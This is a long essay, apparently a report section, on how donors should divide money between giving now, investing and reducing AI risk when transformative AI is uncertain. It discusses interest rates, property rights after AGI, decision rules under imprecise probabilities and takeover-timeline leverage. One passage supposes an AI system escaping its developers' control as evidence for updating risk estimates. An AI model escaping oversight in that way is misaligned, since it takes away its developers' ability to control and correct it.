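For example, suppose two households start with equal wealth, and one saves enough to become 10% richer than the other. Its share of AI labour rises from 50% to 52.4% if λ is 1, and to 59.4% if λ is 4. But the other household has the same reason to save, and if both do so, each has given up consumption and still gets only 50%.

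This race raises interest rates before AI arrives. Lenders give up the chance to buy capital, which would give them a larger claim on AI labour, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. At λ = 1, the one-year rate is 9.85% if households believe a timeline based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and 16.34% if they believe one based on Metaculus, compared with about 3% in both cases without the race. Raising λ to 4, which makes wealth even more decisive, increases the two rates only to 10.87% and 18.51%.

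Households save so much that the return from using machines and buildings falls, and they accept this because owning capital also gives them a claim on AI labour. The high interest rates therefore do not mean that capital has become more productive. A donor who started buying capital late might pay a high price for assets that earned little until AI arrived.

In the model, households at first save about 80% of economic output, which Maresca calls extreme. They all start with the same wealth and beliefs, and none of them fears extinction. Real American interest rates are about 2.9%, so no race to save on this scale has begun. A donor who believes the model but thinks few others do has a reason to buy capital now, because the advantage goes to those who save while others don't. The effect on interest rates is uncertain, because AI could also lower yields by making bond buyers poorer. Andrews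 and Farboodi credit this explanation to a 2026 paper by Maresca.

In Maresca's model, the economy grows by 30% a year after AI arrives. The interest rate settles at about 31% by the model's formula, although Maresca gives it as about 35%. At 31%, a fund grows tenfold in eight and a half years, while the economy grows about ninefold. The fund can then buy ten times as many goods at constant prices, but its share of the world's wealth, which may matter more for political influence or for buying land, hardly changes.

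### Whether owners will keep their wealth

Even a fund that earns a high return is useless if its owners lose control of it. The forum essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* predicts that most owners will keep control. It argues that when human labour loses its value, governments and companies will have less reason to care about people, and people without money will find it much harder to achieve anything. It also argues that radical measures to equalise wealth are unlikely. Society might then become static, with the inequalities that exist when AI arrives becoming permanent. If this is right, money saved before AI arrives could be one of the few remaining ways for outsiders to influence events.

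*How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* uses the French Revolution to argue that owners might lose control of their investments entirely, and that this should affect how people invest now. Property depends on courts, police and governments to enforce it. Those institutions might change completely, and the builders of a powerful AI might not choose to divide future resources in proportion to 2026 shareholdings. However, rich people have usually had more influence over such decisions than poor people.

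In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) examine a similar problem for people who would live on government payments. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because industry needed healthy, educated workers, who could also strike. If robots do all the work, citizens lose that power, and a government could stop paying them. But rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour they don't need. Each taxpayer contributes because the others support a legal system that punishes anyone who refuses, and Trammell and Ho think this could continue.

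A foundation that owns shares but does no work is in much the same position as a pensioner. It keeps its income only while others respect its claim. Some claims are stronger than others, and Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control they give people:

- A basic income leaves the capital with its existing owners, and citizens can only vote for politicians who tax it.
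- A sovereign wealth fund lets the state act as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad.
- Giving capital directly to citizens also gives them the votes attached to their shares.
- The most extreme option gives each citizen a physical switch to turn off some of the machines, much as workers can withdraw their labour by striking.

The ranking suggests that voting shares would be safer for a donor than bonds or non-voting shares if governments became weak or hostile. But voting rights would not protect a donor from a government that seized the shares. Trammell and Ho mention the fear that if self-replicating drones existed, the very rich could use their wealth to dominate everyone else. A foundation worth trillions of dollars would be an obvious target for people with that fear, even if it meant well.

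Partial confiscation is probably more likely than total loss. If a fund grows tenfold and a government takes 90% of the gain, the fund is left with 1.9 times its original value, little better than an ordinary investment. How much this matters depends on the donor's purpose. If the government gives the confiscated money to displaced workers, a donor who wanted to help those workers has lost little, but one who wanted to help poor people in other countries may have lost nearly all the good that money could have done.

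### Whether money will still be scarce

Even secure wealth would be useless to a donor if there were nothing left for it to improve.

A less extreme version of abundance is enough to cancel a very high return. Suppose there is a 10% chance that both a donor's fund and the incomes of the people it would help grow a hundredfold. Otherwise the fund grows by half and incomes stay the same. The average return is more than elevenfold. But under log utility, each dollar does a hundredth as much good in the boom, so the expected good is

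0.1 × 100 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.45

Without the boom's contribution it would be 1.35. The tiny chance of enormous wealth accounts for nearly all of the average return but adds very little to the good the money does.

This calculation applies to raising the incomes of people who share in the boom. Some donors want things that would remain scarce, such as land, energy, or political influence, which depends on having more money than rivals. People may also run out of things to buy for themselves long before they run out of ways to help others, especially if some countries miss the boom or digital minds come to need protection. Money could then remain valuable to donors when most investors no longer cared about it, as the middle row of the share-price table requires.

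A donor who wants influence should compare their fund with total wealth rather than with today's prices. The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion stake is about 0.04% of the world's roughly $500 trillion of wealth. A donor with $1 million has two billionths of it, and would need returns far above everyone else's for that share to matter.

The chance that saved money still helps, q in the two-date illustration, therefore combines several chances. Suppose a donor thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, owners have a 70% chance of keeping control if it does, and there is then a 50% chance that money is still scarce enough to be useful. Multiplying these gives a q of 28%. Under the same square-root assumption, the donor should spend 56% of the money before transformative AI if investments will grow tenfold and 11% if they will grow a hundredfold. With a q of 50%, the figures were 29% and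 4%.

Those shares are probably too low, because the formula treats q and the return as independent. In the scenarios with hundredfold returns, governments would be most tempted to seize wealth, and abundance would be most likely to make that wealth unnecessary.

The chance that money becomes worthless affects how much to save, but not which assets to hold. Andrews and Farboodi point out that it lowers the value of every future payment in the same proportion, so it cancels out when an investor compares two assets that pay on the same date. If there were a 50% chance that money would be useless whether AI was fast or slow, the AI fund in the top row of the first table would do 1.7 units of good instead of 3.4, and the steady fund 1.5 instead of 3.0. The AI fund would still be the better investment, but a donor who could do 2 units of good by spending the dollar today should no longer save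 it.

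## How to choose when the probabilities are disputed

Two donors can agree on what each option would achieve in each scenario and still choose differently if they follow different decision rules. In the four-scenario illustration, a dollar of cash does 1 unit of good in every scenario, investing does the most good in a jobless boom (6 units), and risk reduction helps only if there is an avertable catastrophe (15 units). Expected value favours investing, at 1.66 units, but other rules favour cash or risk reduction.

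### Rules that ignore probability

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Cash always does at least 1 unit of good per dollar, while the other two options may do none, so a donor or government using maximin would choose cash. They would choose it even if it did only 0.01 units per dollar. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a paper on climate economics, describes maximin's choices as too conservative in many cases.

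An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

| Regret | Ordinary progress | Shared boom | Jobless boom | Avertable catastrophe | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers now | 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 14 |
| Invest and give later | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
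| Reduce risk | 1.2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Risk reduction has the smallest maximum regret by a wide margin, but only because its payoff is so high. If that payoff were between 5 and 7 instead of 15, cash would have the smallest maximum regret, and if it were below 5, investing would. The rule also doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is, so risk reduction would still be the choice if the chance were one in a million.

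A donor can lower the largest regret to about 4.3 units by spending 71% of the money on risk reduction and investing the other 29%. This split has an expected value of 1.55, only 7% less than investing everything.

Another approach is to treat every scenario as equally likely, which makes risk reduction worth 3.75 units and investing 1.93. But the result depends on how finely a planner divides the future into scenarios. Splitting ordinary progress into ten versions would give 13 scenarios and, without any change in the world, make risk reduction worth 1.15 units and investing 1.42.

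*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures. It uses expected value to handle uncertain numbers within each model, and minimax regret to choose between policies when nobody knows which model is right. Economists studying AI could do the same, since they disagree mostly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

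### When the evidence supports only a range

Few people are completely ignorant about the chance of a catastrophe. A donor might think the evidence supports any probability from 5% to 20%. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and represent it as a set of probabilities. The table shows the expected value of each option, assuming that any increase in the probability of catastrophe is subtracted from the probability of ordinary progress.

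| Credence in catastrophe | Cash | Investing | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.66 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.54 | 3.00 |

The best option still changes at about 11%, which is inside the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rules for such cases. Some give each option a score, and others only rule options out.

| Rule | What a donor may choose | Result for 5% to 20% |
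|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | The option with the highest minimum expected value | Investing |
| Γ-maximax | The option with the highest maximum expected value | Risk reduction |
| α-maximin | The option with the highest weighted average of its minimum and maximum | Risk reduction if the maximum gets more than 38% of the weight, otherwise investing |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Investing or risk reduction |
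| Maximality | Any option, unless one alternative beats it at every probability | Investing or risk reduction |
| Interval dominance | Any option, unless its maximum is below another's minimum | Investing or risk reduction |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) shows that the last three rules are increasingly permissive. Maximality allows every option that E-admissibility allows, and interval dominance allows every option that maximality allows.

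The decision rules can give different answers about cash if the donor is also unsure how likely the jobless boom is. Suppose its probability could be anywhere from 2%, roughly what the economists' forecasts imply, to 15%. Cash is still never the best option, so E-admissibility rules it out. But no single alternative always beats it. Investing is worth only 0.92 units if the probability of catastrophe is 20% and that of the jobless boom is 2%, and risk reduction is worth only 0.75 if the probability of catastrophe is 5%. Maximality therefore allows cash, and Γ-maximin now chooses it. However, a donor who invested 90% and spent 10% on reducing risk would get at least 1.06 units at every probability in both ranges, so if donors can split their money, even maximality rules out giving it all in cash.

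All of these rules have critics. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object that E-admissibility and maximality let a donor act on one arbitrary probability, however bad the choice is at the others. They also object that Γ-maximin and α-maximin depend only on the extremes of the range. If one more expert's estimate widened the range to 2%–20%, the weight that α-maximin needs to favour risk reduction would rise from 38% to 50%, even if no other expert changed their estimate.

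The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed choosing among the options that E-admissibility allows by first preferring those that keep other good options open, and then using maximin. This rule favours investing, because a donor can sell investments to pay for risk reduction but cannot recover a grant. That holds only if there will still be time to spend the money usefully.

### Whether credences should be precise

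The case for using precise probabilities starts from donors having to do something with their money. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy to make the best guesses one can and maximise expected value. They reply that the best policy under one guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. In the illustration, moving from 10% to 12% changes the choice, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell those figures apart.

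The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives another reason to allow probability ranges. Someone may be unable to choose between two options, even after one of them gets slightly better. If the person had precise credences and thought the options exactly equal, any improvement would break the tie. Many donors probably feel this way about malaria and AI safety, and would still be unable to choose if someone offered to match 1% of their donation to one of them.

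The philosopher Adam Elga raised a well-known objection to the permissive rules, and his example also works with AI timelines. Suppose a donor has no idea whether transformative AI will arrive before 2035, and someone offers two bets in turn. The first wins 15 units if it does and loses 10 if it doesn't. The second wins 15 if it doesn't and loses 10 if it does. The expected value of either bet could be anywhere from −10 to 15, so the permissive rules allow the donor to refuse each one. But accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Some philosophers reply that a good rule can forbid refusing both bets, and others that refusing both is not irrational.

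Very wide ranges also make it impossible to learn. Someone who starts with a range of 0% to 100% will still have that whole range after any ordinary evidence, whereas a narrower range can shift. Suppose an AI system escapes its developers' control, and this is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The range of 5% to 20% becomes 9.5% to 33%, and investing is still slightly better than risk reduction at the low end. After a second, independent failure of the same kind, the low end rises to 17%, and risk reduction is better across the whole range.

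Critics also ask why the range should have exact limits, since 5% and 20% look as arbitrary as a single figure. A donor could instead weight every probability in the range and use the average, but would then have to justify the method of averaging. Equal weights give an average of 12.5%, which favours risk reduction. The geometric mean of the two limits is 10%, which is twice the lower limit and half the upper one, and it favours investing.

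### Aversion to ambiguity and to risk

Ambiguity aversion means preferring known probabilities to unknown ones. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg, uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse.

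A donor who dislikes ambiguity can do better by dividing the money between investments and risk reduction than by giving cash. If 93% goes into investments and 7% into risk reduction, the expected value is about 1.65 whatever the chance of catastrophe, because a higher chance makes the investments worth less and the risk reduction worth more. At the original credence of 10%, dividing the money this way lowers the expected value by less than 1%. It doesn't protect against mistakes about the payoffs. A donor who doubts that saved money would do 6 units of good in a jobless boom has more reason to give cash, because researchers have measured its effects.

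Risk aversion is a separate attitude that applies even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. It also differs from the curvature of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee.

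Theories that allow this second attitude give less weight to gains that happen only in good outcomes. For example, a donor might count each gain by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Investing has a 90% chance of doing at least 0.5 units, a 70% chance of at least 1.2 and a 15% chance of 6. Its value is

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.7² + 4.8 × 0.15² = 0.86

Risk reduction is worth 15 × 0.1² = 0.15, and cash, which is certain, is worth 1.

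This donor is cautious about how much difference their own money makes. A donor who is cautious about how well the world goes will reach almost the opposite conclusion, because for them preventing catastrophe works like insurance. Suppose the world is worth 100 units, but a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening would reduce that to zero. One grant makes the world 1.1 units better if there is no catastrophe, and another cuts the chance of catastrophe to 9%. Both add about 1 unit of expected value. With the squared probabilities, the first adds about 0.9 units and the second adds 100 × (0.91² − 0.9²), or about 1.8.

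Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be risk-averse about their own lives but should maximise expected welfare when their choices affect others. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* adds that philanthropy has no equivalent of going bankrupt, so donors can take bigger risks than investors.

When many donors prefer a certain impact to a risky one, they can do less good as a group. If a thousand donors each save one life for certain, they save a thousand. If each instead takes an independent 2% chance of saving 100 lives, they will probably save around two thousand. This argument is weaker for AI, because grants against the same catastrophe succeed or fail together. Still, the people a donor hopes to help seem to have no reason to care which donor made the difference. Caution about how badly the world could go is easier to defend than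 caution about one's own impact, and it favours prevention.

### Robust decision-making

Governments often have to act when their advisers cannot agree on any probabilities. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that policies built on a single forecast tend to fail, either because people cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or because they agree on it and it turns out to be wrong.

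Robust decision-making, which analysts at the research organisation RAND developed around 2000, looks for policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of carbon taxes and subsidies for cleaner technology by Robalino and Lempert, who built a simulated economy and chose 1,611 combinations of plausible inputs, each representing a possible future. They picked out the five inputs that mattered most, then calculated each policy's regret in each future, which is how far it fell short of the best policy for that future. In the method's last step, analysts search for futures in which the recommended policy fails, so that they can improve it.

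The study also mapped which policy was best for different probabilities. Taxes and subsidies together beat taxes alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and of an economy that departed from standard assumptions about learning and economies of scale. A government can use such a map without agreeing on exact probabilities, because it only has to decide which side of the line between two policies they fall on. The 11% threshold in the illustration works the same way.

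*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma 2025) applies the method to AI. It tests 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures that differ in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how well tasks substitute for each other. Whether the goal is growth or limiting inequality, all of the best packages strongly encourage vertical automation, which improves processes that machines already perform. Sytsma suggests combining this with moderate limits on horizontal automation, in which machines take over people's tasks.

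That conclusion is robust only for the outcomes in the study, income growth and inequality. A government worried about catastrophe might rank the packages differently, because rewarding better automation could also speed up the development of dangerous AI.

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether the method really avoids probabilities. One of Sytsma's measures is the probability that a policy achieves its goals across the simulated futures, and that depends on which futures the analyst simulates. The goal matters too. Suppose an analyst tries catastrophe probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 20%:

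- If the aim is to choose the best option as often as possible, risk reduction wins, because it is best in 60% of cases.
- If the aim is at least 1.5 units per dollar, investing wins, because it always achieves this and risk reduction does so in 67% of cases.
- If the aim is at least 2 units, risk reduction wins again, with 44% of cases against none for investing.

Much of the policy work on AI uses the idea of robustness without the simulations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) looks for labour policies that would make sense to people who are excited, alarmed or patient about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports on a meeting, attended by two members of Congress, about "no-regrets" actions the US government could take. Taken literally, "no-regrets" means that an action is the best choice in every scenario. None of the three options in the illustration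 comes close to meeting that standard, although cheap steps such as training government experts might.

Policies can also adapt. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* recommends robust policies with planned changes of course. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests specific triggers for such changes, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or automation of more than half of AI research. It adds that plans for difficult scenarios often produce tools that are useful in easier ones. Where the same tools work in both cases, donors and governments have a reason to prepare for the worst even if they do not expect it.

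### Planning for the scenarios where one has most influence

Some people set priorities by multiplying the probability of each scenario by their leverage, meaning how much good their work would do if that scenario happened. In AI safety, people mostly use this method to argue about timelines. One reply to Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should focus on short timelines because fewer people are working on that case, the danger is greater, and a world that still resembles today's is easier to plan for.

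Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) answers that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. It gives two people's rough estimates of the chance of a nearly ideal future if there is no takeover and AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The estimates for those years are 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14 from one person, and 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 from the other. The numbers behind the first person's 2045 figure multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, but 2035 still has the highest chance. Early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize power, while late automation gives authoritarian governments more influence.

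On these figures, work aimed at 2027 has more leverage than work aimed at 2035 only if it can reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more, depending on whose estimates one uses. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a short time. An illustrative funder shows how the parts fit together:

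| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Reduction in takeover risk, in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Share of the total expected good | 18% | 60% | 22% |

The 2035 case matters most to this funder, although it is neither the most likely nor the one where a grant reduces risk most. These results are fragile, and Forethought says that estimates made on another day could have put 2027 first. It also recommends that people who want to improve the future after transformative AI arrives, rather than prevent a takeover, focus on arrival more than ten years away, when takeover is less likely to make their work pointless.

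Multiplying probability by leverage gives the same answer as expected value if the planner counts what an action does in every scenario. But planners may start to act as if the high-leverage scenario were certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an avertable catastrophe, and a project does 20 units of good in that scenario but 2 units of harm otherwise. A planner who considers only the catastrophe will prefer it to ordinary risk reduction, which does 15 units of good in the catastrophe and has no effect otherwise. Yet the project's expected value is only 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, compared with 1.5 for ordinary risk reduction. A public campaign that promises AI will transform the world by 2027 could be such a project, because people may ignore its organisers' later warnings if the prediction fails.

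Each convenient assumption in a plan also lowers the chance that the plan will work. A plan might need AI to arrive soon (20%), the leading company to cooperate (50%) and one safety technique to work (30%). If these are independent, there is only a 3% chance that all three hold, so the plan would have to do about 33 times as much good in that case to match a plan that works in every case. Forethought gives the example of safety research aimed at short timelines, which avoids much of this problem because it also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer.

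### Dividing the budget

Coefficient Giving divides large budgets among four worldviews instead of choosing one. Each worldview combines moral views, factual beliefs and strategies, and each has a different focus: global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress, or animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving funds each one largely according to how credible it finds that worldview, and accepts that the result will not do the most good by any single standard.

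One argument is that some disagreements about values have no neutral solution. If animal suffering matters even a little, work against factory farming may do far more good than global health programmes, and if it doesn't matter, that work is worthless. More evidence about farms would not settle this. The argument is weaker for disagreements about AI scenarios, which are mostly about facts. If two donors want to help the same people but disagree about the chance of a jobless boom, evidence could in principle settle it.

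How much less good a donor does by dividing a budget depends on how quickly returns diminish. If they don't diminish at all, putting a third of the money into each option in the illustration has an expected value of 1.39 units per dollar, 16% less than investing everything. If they diminish as in the earlier example of a $100 million fund, an equal split does only 4.5% less good than the best division, while investing everything does 13% less. For a large donor, an equal split may therefore be a smaller mistake than putting everything into the option that looks best. Coefficient Giving agrees that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

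Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that a funder who divides a budget among worldviews and spends each share separately may miss changes that would be better by every worldview's standards. Suppose the health team can fund malaria nets that do 10 units of good by its own standard and none by the catastrophe team's, or vaccine factories that do 9 units by its own standard and 8 by the catastrophe team's. The catastrophe team has the same choice in reverse, between a project that only it values, at 10 units, and one worth 9 to itself and 8 to the health team. If each team chooses alone, both end up with 10 units, but if both choose the projects they each value, both get 17.

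Teams could also trade over time. A team that expects transformative AI soon could spend more of the budget now and give up part of its share in the 2030s, when it expects money to be useless. A team that expects transformative AI much later would also gain from this trade. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2030s, the funder would have to enforce the agreement, because the first team might have changed its forecast and want its money back.
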